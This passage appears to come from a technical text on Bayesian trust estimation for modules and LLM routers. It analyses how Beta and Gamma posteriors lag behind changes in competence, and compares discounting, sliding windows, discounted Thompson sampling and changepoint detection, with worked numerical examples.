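REDEREF's impairment test corresponds to the first row. Before the controller drops it, a module that falls to 0.75 produces three times as many failures as one that falls to 0.5, because each task provides less evidence against it.

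The last column shows that the delay is proportional to the length of the good record. For a fall from 0.946 to 0.5 with a threshold of 0.8, the delay is always about 49% of that length, so a module that has worked well for a year will stay above the threshold for almost six months after it breaks. Rare changes therefore offer little protection, because the record grows longer between them. Chauvin and colleagues measured an average of one change about every 424 days across their 189 endpoints. A module that handles 1,000 tasks a day would by then have a record of 424,000 results, and its estimate would take another 206 days to fall to 0.8.

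The same problem affects routers, which choose a language model for each request. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) notes that a router that weights its whole history equally may need hundreds or thousands of new observations to override an outdated estimate.

The delay also follows from the gains and losses on each task. The previous section set the threshold at c = L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. The posterior mean α/(α + β) equals this threshold exactly when αG = βL. The controller therefore drops a module only when the total loss from its failures has offset the total gain from its successes, including the pseudo-counts in the prior. With L = 4G, module A's record has a net value of 191 − 4 × 11 = 147 successes. After its competence falls to 0.5, each task loses the value of 1.5 successes on average, so the delay is 147/1.5 = 98 tasks,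 as before.

Comparing the threshold with the 95% lower bound helps only a little, because the controller would drop A only after about 64 tasks.

### False confidence

After those 98 tasks, A's expected posterior is Beta(240, 60). Its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{301}}\approx0.023.$$

The posterior's 95% interval for θ is about 0.75 to 0.84, but the true competence is 0.5, which is 13 standard deviations below the posterior mean. Under this posterior, the probability that θ is 0.5 or less is under one in a trillion trillion.

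The arithmetic is correct, but the posterior describes uncertainty about a single θ that produced all 300 results and will produce the next one. More results do narrow down that θ, if it exists. But the model assigns zero probability to θ having changed, so no sequence of results can make the posterior reflect that possibility.

A's standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.023 after the jump because success rates near one half vary more than rates near one, not because the model has detected a problem. The overconfidence lasts a long time. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/(N + n), faster than the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√(N + n), so the true success rate eventually falls within two standard deviations of the mean. For A, whose true rate is now 0.5, this takes about 7,900 tasks after the jump.

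The log has enough information to reveal the change much sooner. The predictive check described earlier gives about 47 expected successes in A's next 50 tasks, but a competence of 0.5 would produce only about 25.

### Failure rates

The same derivation works for the Gamma, with hours in place of tasks. If a record of b hours has mean rate m and the true rate rises to r, the expected estimate reaches a level c after

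$$T=\frac{b\,(c-m)}{r-c}\ \text{hours}.$$

Module B, the monitoring service at Gamma(2, 1000 hours), has an estimated rate of 0.002 failures per hour. If its true rate rises tenfold to 0.02, the estimate takes 1000 × 0.008/0.01 = 800 hours to reach 0.01. In that time, more than a month of continuous running, the module fails about 16 times, compared with one or two at the old rate.

The expected posterior is then Gamma(18, 1800 hours), with a standard deviation of 0.0024. The true rate is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and the posterior gives about one chance in 3,000 that the rate is at least that high. This error affects plans that rely on the estimate. At the moment of the jump, the formula from the first section gives B a 0.83 chance of running for 100 hours without a failure, but the true chance is 0.14. After 800 hours and 16 failures, the calculated chance is still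 0.38.

### Gradual drift

Competence can also decline without a single identifiable event. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right output for a given input changes. Even if nobody changes the model, a module that reads contracts can get worse because it receives longer contracts (data drift) or because the law has changed (concept drift).

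Suppose a module starts at θ₀ and loses an amount δ with each task. After n tasks its competence is θ₀ − δn, but the average over all its results is about θ₀ − δn/2. The plain average is therefore too high by

$$\frac{\delta n}{2}.$$

A module that starts at 0.95 and loses 0.001 per task is at 0.55 after 400 tasks. Its average is still 0.75, so the average lags the current value by 0.2.

A good earlier record makes the lag worse. If module A's competence starts to fall by 0.001 per task after its first 200 results, then 400 tasks later its competence is 0.546 but its expected estimate is 0.813. Its competence drops below a threshold of 0.8 within 146 tasks of the start of the decline, but its estimate takes about 428 tasks to do so, and by then its competence is 0.517.

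Without an earlier record, the estimate always lags by half of the total change, however slowly performance drifts. If a module falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the lag is 0.2 whether the fall takes 400 tasks or 400,000. The slower decline produces more false confidence. After 400 results the truth is about nine standard deviations from the estimate, and after 400,000 it is nearly 300. Unlike the error after a jump, the lag keeps growing for as long as the drift continues.

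### Alternating between good and bad states

Some modules break, recover and break again. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that on 16 June about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing at about that rate for another 80 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes nearly three hours of raised error rates on 24 August. If requests arrived evenly, the June incident added less than 0.03 percentage points to Opus 4.8's average error rate for the month. That average is accurate, but it would have been a poor guide to whether to send a request during those two hours.

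In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) say the Beta model is seriously limited because it assigns each agent one fixed probability of success. Their example is an agent that switches between a normal mode and a "do not disturb" mode. They describe such agents with a hidden Markov model, in which the agent moves between states at random and the observer sees only the results.

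For example, suppose a module succeeds on 95% of tasks in its good state and 20% in its bad one. After each task, it leaves the good state with probability 0.01 and the bad state with probability 0.04. Good spells then last 100 tasks on average and bad ones 25, so the module spends 80% of its time in the good state. The plain posterior converges to

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.20=0.80.$$

As with the streaks of failures described earlier, the long-run average of 0.80 is accurate over many tasks but misleading for the next one, because the module's competence on that task is either 0.95 or 0.20.

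Recent results show fairly clearly which state the module is in. Five failures in a row are very unlikely in the good state, and after them the chance of success on the next task is about 0.23. The same five failures would hardly change the plain posterior. At Beta(8000, 2000), its mean would fall from 0.8000 to 0.7996.

Ignoring the states can also lead the controller to choose the wrong module. Suppose a second module has a constant success rate of 85%. Its long-run average is higher than the first module's, so the controller would give it every task and complete 85% of them. If the controller always had access to the first module's current state, it could use that module in good spells and the second in bad ones, and complete 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 93% of tasks. Because the states are hidden, a real controller could achieve only part of that gain.

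### Modules that have improved

The delay works against modules that get better, too. Suppose a module has the reverse of A's record, Beta(11, 191), and its developer fixes it so that its competence becomes 0.95. The formula gives

$$n=\frac{202\times(0.8-0.054)}{0.95-0.8}\approx1004$$

tasks before its estimate reaches 0.8, about ten times as long as A's fall from 0.946 to 0.8. The old record is equally long in both cases. The difference is that the new competence is only 0.15 above the threshold, whereas the broken module A was 0.3 below it, and that the repaired module's estimate has much further to travel.

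A temporary fault combines both delays. If A's competence falls to 0.5 for 698 tasks, its estimate drops to 0.6 and its record grows to 900 pseudo-counts. After a complete repair, the estimate needs another 1,237 tasks to get back to 0.8. A user of Claude Code who kept a plain estimate through March 2026 would have had this problem in April, because the poor results from the lower reasoning setting would still have counted in full after Anthropic reversed that setting.

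These figures assume that the module keeps receiving tasks, since without new results its estimate doesn't recover at all.

Precision estimates rise more slowly after an improvement than they fall after a decline of the same size, even when no threshold is close to the new value. For example, if a sensor at Gamma(101, 101), with a mean precision of 1, starts making errors twice as large, its true precision falls to 0.25, and its estimate takes 101 readings to fall to 0.5. If a sensor at Gamma(101, 404), with a mean precision of 0.25, starts making errors half as large, its estimate takes 404 readings to rise to 0.5. The difference arises because each large error adds a lot to the second parameter, and it takes many small errors to dilute the large ones already in the total.

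## Giving old results less weight

The plain posterior reacts slowly to change because every result keeps its full weight forever. The simplest fix is to limit the total weight of past results, either by shrinking the old counts a little after each task or by dropping results beyond a certain age. Both methods keep the updating simple, but they make the estimate permanently less precise.

### Discounting and sliding windows

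Discounting multiplies the old counts by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, before adding each new result. Let S and F be the discounted numbers of successes and failures, both starting at zero. After each task, the controller sets

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{after a success:}\quad & S\leftarrow\gamma S+1, & F&\leftarrow\gamma F\\
\text{after a failure:}\quad & S\leftarrow\gamma S, & F&\leftarrow\gamma F+1
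\end{aligned}
$$

and the estimate is Beta(α₀ + S, β₀ + F), where α₀ and β₀ are the prior's pseudo-counts, which never shrink.

A result from k tasks ago has weight γᵏ. The weights add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the largest effective sample size the estimate can reach. This limit is 20 results for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

ElSalamouny and colleagues illustrate the effect with γ = 0.5 and a uniform prior. After five successes, the plain estimate is 6/7, or 0.86, and the discounted one is 0.75. One failure then lowers the plain estimate to 0.75 and the discounted one to just under 0.5. This γ is extreme, but early systems used values not much larger. Jøsang and Ismail simulated their forgetting factor at 0.9 and 0.7, which limit the total weight of the record to that of ten results and about three results, respectively.

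A sliding window keeps the last W results at full weight and drops everything older. The controller has to store those W results in order so that it can remove the oldest when a new one arrives. An old result has no effect after W tasks, whereas a discounted result always keeps a little weight. *BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) uses a window in a router that picks a language model for each step of a long search for better algorithms. Early in a search almost any change is an improvement, so if old results kept their full weight, a model that did well then could keep a high score long after its suggestions had stopped helping.

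For a failure rate, the controller has to discount both the failure count and the hours. If it discounted only the failures, the hours would keep growing and the estimated rate would fall towards zero. With a discount factor of γ per hour, the discounted hours level off at 1/(1 − γ).

Discounting works less well than in the Beta case when failures are rare, because the discounted record has to be long enough to contain several failures. Module B, the monitoring service, fails 0.002 times per hour and has the prior Gamma(1, 100 hours). With γ = 0.999, its record counts for at most 1,000 hours. If its failure rate rises tenfold, the estimate takes about 590 hours to reach 0.01, only somewhat better than the 800 hours without discounting. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 59 hours, but the record then covers only 100 hours, in which a healthy B would usually not fail at all. The estimate for a healthy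 B then averages 0.006, three times the true rate, and a single chance failure pushes it above 0.01.

Precision estimates also need both parameters discounted. The estimate for the previous section's sensor took 404 readings to reach 0.5 after the sensor improved. With γ = 0.95 and a weak prior, it takes about 22.

### Why the prior stays fixed

Multiplying all of α and β by γ, including the prior, saves storing the prior separately. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) do this in *The Silent Scholar Problem* for an agent that tracks how likely various claims are to be true. They want the agent's uncertainty never to reach zero, so that it always has a reason to look for new evidence. They show that the uncertainty stays above zero as long as evidence both for and against a claim keeps arriving.

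That condition fails when a module has a long run of successes. Suppose a module starts at Beta(1, 1) and succeeds 100 times in a row, with γ = 0.95. If the prior shrinks too, β falls to 0.006 and the estimate becomes 0.9997, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Evidence equivalent to 20 results can't justify that much confidence. If the prior is fixed, β stays at 1 and the estimate levels off at 21/22, or 0.95. Shrinking the prior also causes a problem when a module is idle, because both parameters shrink towards zero. The Beta distribution then puts nearly all its probability close to 0 and 1, as if the module must be either useless or perfect.

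BOTS, a system for choosing training problems, shows the fixed prior at work on a model whose success rate is meant to change. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, train language models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Problems that the model always or never solves teach it little, so the system looks for problems it solves about half the time. It keeps a Beta estimate for each problem and uses Thompson sampling to pick those whose drawn success rate is closest to 0.5. At each training step it updates

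$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+(1-\gamma)\alpha_0+\text{new successes},$$

and does the same for β with failures. This mixes a little of the original prior back in at every step. Substituting α = α₀ + S gives S ← γS + new successes, so it is the same rule as before, written differently.

The model attempts each chosen problem 16 times, and the default γ is 0.9 per step, so the record for one problem counts as at most 160 attempts. For problems the model hasn't just attempted, BOTS adds a small amount of estimated evidence, based on how a weaker and a stronger model did on them.

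Shen and colleagues compared values of γ while training a small model on mathematics. With γ = 0.9, the model needed 72% of the training steps to match the best score from randomly chosen problems. The figures were 78% for γ = 0.5, 86% for 0.8 and 89% for 0.95. With γ = 1, which keeps old results at full weight, the model didn't match that score during the run because the estimates fell behind its improvement. It also didn't match the score with γ = 0, because the estimates rested on so little evidence that the choice of problems was nearly random. The percentages don't follow a smooth curve, and each is an average of only three runs, so the experiment is better evidence against the two extremes than for 0.9 in particular.

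### What module A gains and loses

The table shows how discounting affects the estimate for module A, the classifier with a success rate of 0.95, when its competence falls to 0.5. It gives the average number of tasks after the fall before the estimate drops below each of two thresholds. The discounted and windowed estimates start from a uniform prior, and A has completed enough tasks before the fall for both to reach their full sample size.

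| Estimate | Below 0.8 | Below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain posterior, 202 pseudo-counts | 98 tasks | 698 tasks |
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | 7 tasks | 28 tasks |
| Window of 39 results | 12 tasks | 30 tasks |

The discounted estimate takes three or four failures to cross 0.8, compared with 49 for the plain posterior. More importantly, its delay doesn't depend on how long A worked well beforehand. After a year of good results, the delay in the first row would be much longer, while the other two would stay the same.

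The discounted posterior is also less misleading while its mean falls toward the true value of 0.5. When the mean reaches 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.08, so the true value is between three and four standard deviations away, compared with 13 for the plain posterior. When the mean reaches 0.6, the true value is within one standard deviation.

The drawback of discounting is that the estimate keeps fluctuating, however many results come in. While A is healthy, the standard deviation of its discounted estimate stays at about 0.03. The plain estimate's standard deviation is half that after 200 results and below 0.01 after 1,000. With γ = 0.95, no amount of data could reliably distinguish A from a module that is right 93% of the time. The discounted estimate also occasionally drops below 0.8 by chance. Three failures in a row are enough to cause this, and overall it happens on somewhat less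 than 1% of tasks. A controller that permanently excludes a module the first time its estimate drops below 0.8 will therefore eventually exclude a good one.

Discounting also makes a weak prior matter more. In the plain posterior, the two pseudo-counts of a uniform prior soon become negligible. With γ = 0.95, they remain two out of 22 counts however many results arrive, which holds A's average estimate at 0.91 instead of 0.95. The estimate falls below 0.8 quickly partly because it starts from this lower value. A prior with a realistic mean removes the bias, so choosing one is worth more effort under discounting.

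### Balancing noise against lag

A shorter memory gives a noisier estimate, and a longer one lags further behind a changing module. To find the best compromise, we can calculate both errors, leaving the prior aside. If competence stays at θ, the discounted average of the results has variance

$$(1-\gamma)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)\,(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\cdots)\;=\;\theta(1-\theta)\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

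A plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) results would have the same variance. For γ = 0.95 that is 39 results, which is why the table used a window of 39. The Beta formula is based on only 20 results plus the prior, so it gives A a standard deviation of 0.06, although the estimate fluctuates by only about 0.03. The extra width helps allow for recent changes, but the method doesn't ensure that it is the right size.

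Now suppose competence drifts by d per task. The average age of the evidence, measured from the next task, is 1/(1 − γ) tasks, so the estimate lags by d/(1 − γ). Writing N for the effective sample size 1/(1 − γ), the expected squared error is approximately

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{2N}+d^2N^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$N=\sqrt[3]{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{4d^2}}.$$

With θ = 0.8 and a drift of 0.001 per task, the best N is 34 results, or γ = 0.971:

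| γ | Effective sample size | Error from noise | Error from lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.092 | 0.010 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
| 0.971 | 34 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.104 |

Even the best setting leaves an error of about 0.06. Because of the cube root, the result isn't very sensitive to d. If the drift is ten times slower, the best memory is less than five times as long, and the error falls only by about half.

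Jumps lead to a different rule. If a jump of size Δ comes once in L tasks, the squared error after each jump adds up to about Δ²N/2. Spread over L tasks and added to the noise, this gives a best N of

$$N=\frac{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)\,L}}{\Delta}.$$

For jumps of 0.3 every 1,000 tasks and θ(1 − θ) = 0.16, the best N is 42. Even a very mild discount removes most of the delay that a long record causes. The module in the previous section handled 1,000 tasks a day and changed once every 424,000 tasks, and its plain estimate took 206 days to react. For jumps of 0.3 at that rate, the best N is about 870. With that N, a fall from 0.95 to 0.5 would bring the estimate down to 0.8 in about 350 tasks, or eight hours.

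### When discounting helps and when it harms

Many modules move back and forth between better and worse states, rather than drifting steadily or jumping once. ElSalamouny and colleagues modeled such modules with the hidden Markov model from the previous section and derived the exact error of the discounted Beta estimate. This error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the module's true chance of success on its next task.

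Their example has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each task, the module stays in its state with a fixed probability and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. The plain posterior converges to the overall average of 0.5. Working their formula through for three staying probabilities gives these typical errors (square roots of the average squared error):

| Probability of staying | Average stay | Error without discounting | Best γ | Error with best γ |
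|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 tasks | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 tasks | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 tasks | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Discounting helps most when the module stays in each state long enough for the recent results to reflect that state. When the probability of staying is below one half, the last few results come from a state that the module has probably left, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found that not discounting is best. Not discounting is also best if the module never changes state. Between these two cases, the choice of γ matters a lot. In the middle row, γ = 0.99 gives an error of 0.28, twice the error of the best γ.

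The same calculation applies to the previous section's alternating module, which succeeds on 95% of tasks in good spells and 20% in bad ones. The best γ for that module is about 0.75, which gives a memory of only four results and roughly halves the error.

#### Is discounting ad hoc?

ElSalamouny and colleagues call discounting an ad hoc fix because it compensates for the consequences of assuming a fixed competence without replacing that assumption. The method doesn't model how often competence changes or by how much, so there is no principled way to set γ. One published rule sets γ to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of results over which behaviour is roughly constant, but it gives no way to estimate m. ElSalamouny and colleagues would rather model the changes explicitly and derive the competence estimate from that model.

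Discounting old results has some theoretical justification. For a failure rate, it can follow exactly from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the current estimate is Gamma(a, b), and the rate is then multiplied by a random factor η/γ, where η has a Beta(γa, (1 − γ)a) distribution. The factor averages one, so the expected rate stays the same, and the new distribution is exactly Gamma(γa, γb), which is the old one with both parameters multiplied by γ. The assumption is somewhat contrived, because it makes the size of the change depend on how much data the controller has. For a quantity that drifts at random and is measured with normally distributed errors, the exact Bayesian estimate also eventually becomes an average in which the weights decline exponentially with the age of the measurements.

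The Beta version has no such exact derivation, but Shen and colleagues show that it follows from a simple rule. The rule raises the current distribution to the power γ, which flattens it, multiplies it by the prior raised to the power 1 − γ, and then updates with the new results as usual. This always gives another Beta distribution.

The practical case for discounting is stronger. An explicit model of states needs the number of states, their success rates and the probabilities of switching, and a controller rarely has enough data to learn these for every module and kind of task. Discounting needs only γ. But because the same γ applies in a quiet month and in the hour after a breakdown, discounting can't adjust the weight of old results to the situation. Exact inference with an assumed probability of change, which the next section covers, can make this adjustment.

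### Discounted Thompson sampling

A controller that chooses between modules must also notice when a neglected one improves. In the earlier example, a module at Beta(3, 9) was repaired, but ordinary Thompson sampling gave it only about a 5-in-100-million chance per task of drawing above 0.9. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) addresses this by discounting every module's counts after every task, including those of modules the controller didn't use. An idle module's distribution therefore widens, and the controller eventually draws a high value from it.

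With γ = 0.99, the two successes and eight failures shrink to 0.27 and 1.07 after 200 idle tasks. The estimate is then Beta(1.27, 2.07), and the chance of drawing above 0.9 is about 1%. After 300 idle tasks, that chance is about 4.5%, and the module will very probably have received a task by then, rather than after about 60 years. If it then gets consecutive tasks, 18 successes in a row raise its mean to 0.9, compared with 78 when the old failures count in full.

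The mean of an idle module stays almost constant, as Raj and Kalyani describe it, only while the prior is negligible. In this example it rises from 0.25 to 0.38 because the estimate moves back toward the prior. The prior therefore determines how often the controller retries modules it has stopped using. With a uniform prior, the value drawn for a long-idle module exceeds 0.9 one time in ten, however bad the module's record was, so a controller with many weak modules would waste a lot of work on them. With Beta(1, 3), it exceeds 0.9 one time in a thousand.

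The effect of γ also depends on whether it applies after every task in the system or only after a module's own tasks. An earlier method discounted only the module it had just used, so the estimates for neglected modules don't change while those modules go unused. Discounting every module after every task can erase most of the evidence about modules that receive only scheduled tests. At one test every 255 tasks, γ = 0.99 reduces each result to 8% of its weight before the next one arrives. The module's record is then never worth more than 1.1 results, and with a uniform prior the mean can't rise above 0.68 even if the module passes every test. A controller that combines scheduled tests with discounting after every task should follow a promising test with several more in quick succession.

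#### Bounds on the losses

As before, regret is the expected number of successes lost, but now the comparison is with whichever module is best at each moment. Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that if performance changes abruptly B times in T tasks, discounted Thompson sampling can keep the regret to about

$$\sqrt{TB},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the √T limit of Garivier and Moulines in how it grows with T. It requires γ = 1 − √(B/T), so ten changes in 100,000 tasks call for γ = 0.99. That is the same square root as in the rule for jumps above, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows the number of changes in advance.

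Their proof covers a version with Gaussian distributions instead of Beta ones. Qi and colleagues knew of no regret bound for the discounted Beta version, for which Raj and Kalyani had derived only the probability of picking the worse of two modules at a given moment. Thompson sampling with a sliding window did have a bound, of the same order as the Gaussian one for abrupt changes. The Gaussian bound contains a constant of e²⁵, about 72 billion, so it describes how losses grow but is too loose to give a useful estimate of their size in practice. For gradual change, the bound depends on how often two modules perform almost equally well, because small differences take many tasks to detect.

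Losses grow faster when the set of modules changes. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, study a service that can run only a limited number of language models at once and can swap them only at set times, while new models keep becoming available. They prove that the regret of any method can grow in proportion to T^(2/3), and give a method that achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Over a million tasks, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. If the service swaps models more often, it finds good new ones sooner but has less time to learn how good each model is. Each model's average quality stays the same, so this isn't a result about changing competence. Discounting wouldn't help, because the old results are still accurate and the controller has none for the new models.

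### Two routers tested in 2026

Evidence from language-model routers is still limited, and the two most relevant studies don't use Beta estimates. Taberner-Miller's router, ParetoBandit, predicts each model's quality score from features of the request, using a linear model with Gaussian uncertainty. It discounts old results by a factor of γ = 0.997 per request, which gives it a memory of about 333 requests. In one test, Mistral-Large's scores dropped by 18% for 608 requests and then returned to normal, while its price stayed the same.

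With a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50% during the drop. In the 608 requests after the recovery, the share rose only to 54%, and average quality reached 97.5% of its original level. Discounting let the router begin to return to the repaired model, but Mistral's share was still well below its original level after almost two full memory lengths. The test used scores from a fixed set of recorded answers and added the drop artificially, so it had none of the delays and gaps of real feedback.

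Taberner-Miller also found that discounting old results can make the router overspend. Its estimates for idle models, some of them expensive, become less certain, and it gives a bonus to models with uncertain estimates. Before anything had changed, a version with discounting but no active budget control spent 2.6 times the tightest budget, while a version without discounting spent 1.07 times the budget. ParetoBandit therefore adjusts a penalty on cost after every request and limits the bonus for idle models.

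In the second study, forgetting made no measurable difference. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, simulated 4,800 requests with two changes in the models and the mix of requests. Their router, which fits a linear regression to the last 700 requests, achieved 97.6% of the value of an ideal router that always knew the true qualities. A version that used the full history did equally well. A router that stopped learning after the first 400 requests achieved 96.9%, only about three percentage points below the ideal, so there was little to gain from forgetting. The histories were also short, and old results do more damage as the record gets longer.

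Their theory agrees with the drift calculation above. Their best window length is proportional to the drift per task raised to the power −2/3, as is N in the cube-root formula.

### Choosing γ from the log

All the formulas for γ need to know how fast performance changes. When that is unknown, the controller can choose γ by checking which value would have predicted its own log best. For each candidate, it goes through the log in order and, before looking at each result, records the probability that the estimate gave to a success:

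$$p_t=\frac{\alpha_0+S}{\alpha_0+\beta_0+S+F}.$$

It then adds −ln pₜ to the candidate's penalty if the task succeeded and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it failed, and updates S and F. It selects the candidate with the lowest total penalty. Each prediction uses only earlier results, so a long memory doesn't lower the penalty merely by fitting past results. The fixed prior keeps pₜ away from 0 and 1, where one unexpected result would make the penalty infinite. For a failure rate, the penalty is the negative log of the predicted probability of the number of failures observed in each hour.

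While module A is healthy, the penalty with γ = 0.95 is about 0.015 higher per task than it would be if the true competence were known, whereas the plain posterior adds almost nothing once its record is long. In the 200 tasks after A's competence falls to 0.5, the extra penalty is about 56 with the plain posterior and between 6 and 7 with γ = 0.95. Using γ = 0.95 therefore avoids about as much penalty after one such fall as it adds over about 3,000 healthy tasks. The controller stores only S, F and the total penalty for each candidate, so five candidates take 15 numbers per module, and it can keep comparing them as it works.

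The log has to contain some changes in performance, or this method will result in no forgetting. Taberner-Miller found this when she tuned her router on data without any changes. She then scored each setting on both unchanged data and data in which the most-used model suddenly got much worse, and looked for the point beyond which improving one score would lower the other too much. That gave γ = 0.997, which lowered the router's performance on unchanged data by about 0.08%. When a module's log has too few failures or changes to be informative, similar modules can share one γ chosen from their combined logs.

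If a broken module does far more harm than a wrongly excluded good one, it is justified to use a smaller γ than the one that best predicts the logged results. But forgetting old results faster also lets a module that misbehaves on purpose regain trust quickly. The section on manipulation covers this problem.

Another approach uses the data to continuously adjust how much weight old results get. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, object to discount factors that programmers must set by hand. Their method compares the estimate based on a module's past record with its latest results, and gives the record less weight when the two disagree. In simulations, it tracked agents that changed their behaviour frequently, without anyone having to tune a discount factor.

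## Detecting a change and restarting the estimate

A controller can work out when a module's competence changed, instead of forgetting old results at a constant rate. It can then keep its whole record while the module is steady and stop relying on earlier results after a change.

### One posterior for each possible run length

The run length is the number of results since the last change of competence. The controller can't observe it, so *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method for calculating the probability of every possible value. For each run length r, the controller stores a Beta posterior based only on the last r results and a weight w_r, the probability that r is the true run length. The method also needs a hazard h, the assumed probability that competence changes from one task to the next. With h = 0.001, changes come once in 1,000 tasks on average.

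When a result arrives, each posterior has already given it some probability p_r. For a success this is α_r/(α_r + β_r), and for a failure it is β_r/(α_r + β_r). The new weights are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no change:}\quad & w_{r+1}\;\propto\;(1-h)\,w_r\,p_r\\
\text{change:}\quad & w_0\;\propto\;h\sum_r w_r\,p_r
\end{aligned}
$$

The controller scales the weights so they add up to one, adds the latest task result to the counts of every existing run, and starts a new run of length zero from the prior. Its estimate for the next task is the average of the posterior means, weighted by w_r. Weight shifts toward the run lengths that predicted the latest results well.

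The same recursion works with the Gamma updates. Adams and MacKay used a Gamma prior on precision to track the volatility of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and a Gamma prior on a failure rate to track deadly coal mine explosions from 1851 to 1962. They gave no figures for false alarms or missed changes in either demonstration.

### Five failures in a row

Suppose module A, the classifier at Beta(191, 11), fails its next five tasks. Under a fresh Beta(1, 1), the probability of five failures is

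$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac16,$$

and under A's old record it is

$$\tfrac{11}{202}\cdot\tfrac{12}{203}\cdot\tfrac{13}{204}\cdot\tfrac{14}{205}\cdot\tfrac{15}{206}\approx 0.000001.$$

The failures are therefore about 160,000 times more likely if A changed just before the first of them than if it had not changed. If the prior odds of a change at that point were 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are about 160 to 1 in favour.

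The table shows the full recursion with h = 0.001, assuming A's existing record is known to be a single run. The last two columns show the plain posterior and the discounted estimate from the previous section.

| Failures in a row | Probability of a change | Run-length estimate | Discounted, γ = 0.95 | Plain posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
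| 2 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The run-length estimate reacts less than the discounted estimate to the first two failures, which could easily be due to chance, and much more to the next three.

A healthy module with a competence of 0.95 fails three times in a row about once in 8,400 tasks, so the estimate will sometimes drop to 0.52 even though the module has not changed. Because the controller still has the old record, two successes on the next two tasks shift weight back to the long run and raise the estimate to 0.80 and then 0.88. A controller that deleted the old counts as soon as a change seemed likely would have to rebuild them from nothing.

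### How long detection takes

Each result changes the odds that A has changed. If A's competence has fallen from 0.946 to 0.5, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.054, or about 9, and a success multiplies them by 0.5/0.946, or about 0.53. The average gain in the logarithm of the odds is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old. For a new competence p and an old competence q, it is

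$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The odds start near h, so the evidence has to multiply them by about 1/h. The approximate delay is therefore

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/h)}{D}.$$

For A, with h = 0.001:

| New competence | D | Tasks until detection | Successes lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 55 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.0163 | 420 | 19 |
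| 0.93 | 0.0022 | 3,200 | 50 |

Every method is slow to detect small declines. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms must be rare, no detector can have a worst-case delay much shorter than this formula gives, with 1/h replaced by the average time between false alarms. Halving the size of a decline roughly quadruples the delay, so small declines also do more total damage before detection, as the last column shows.

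The delay depends only weakly on h. Setting the hazard ten times too low delays detection of a fall to 0.5 by three tasks. Even for the earlier module that handles 1,000 tasks a day and changes once in 424,000 tasks, the delay is about 16 tasks, or less than half an hour. The plain posterior took 206 days to fall to 0.8, and the best discount factor took about eight hours. Large repairs are just as easy to detect. When the competence of the module at Beta(11, 191) rises to 0.95, detection takes about three tasks, while the plain posterior took 1,004 to reach 0.8.

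These figures assume that both competences are known. Having to estimate the new one adds to the delay, and a short record may not determine the old one precisely. A's 200 results leave 0.90 quite plausible as its original competence. The density of Beta(191, 11) at 0.90 is 0.91, close to the uniform prior's density of 1, so even an unlimited number of results at 0.90 would raise the odds of a change at a given point by only about 10%. The estimate would instead combine the new results with the old ones. This does little harm while the record is short, and a record of 2,000 results would make the same decline detectable.

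When a failure rate rises from m to r, the divergence per hour is r ln(r/m) − (r − m). If module B's rate rises from 0.002 to 0.02 failures per hour and h is 0.001 per hour, detection takes about 250 hours and five failures, again assuming both rates are known. The plain posterior took 800 hours and 16 failures to reach 0.01.

When the controller detects a change, it also has only a rough estimate of the module's new competence. Nine tasks after A's competence falls to 0.5, the new run contains about nine results, and its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.14. That is precise enough for the controller to stop using A, but not to rank A against other weak modules.

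### Cost and shortcuts

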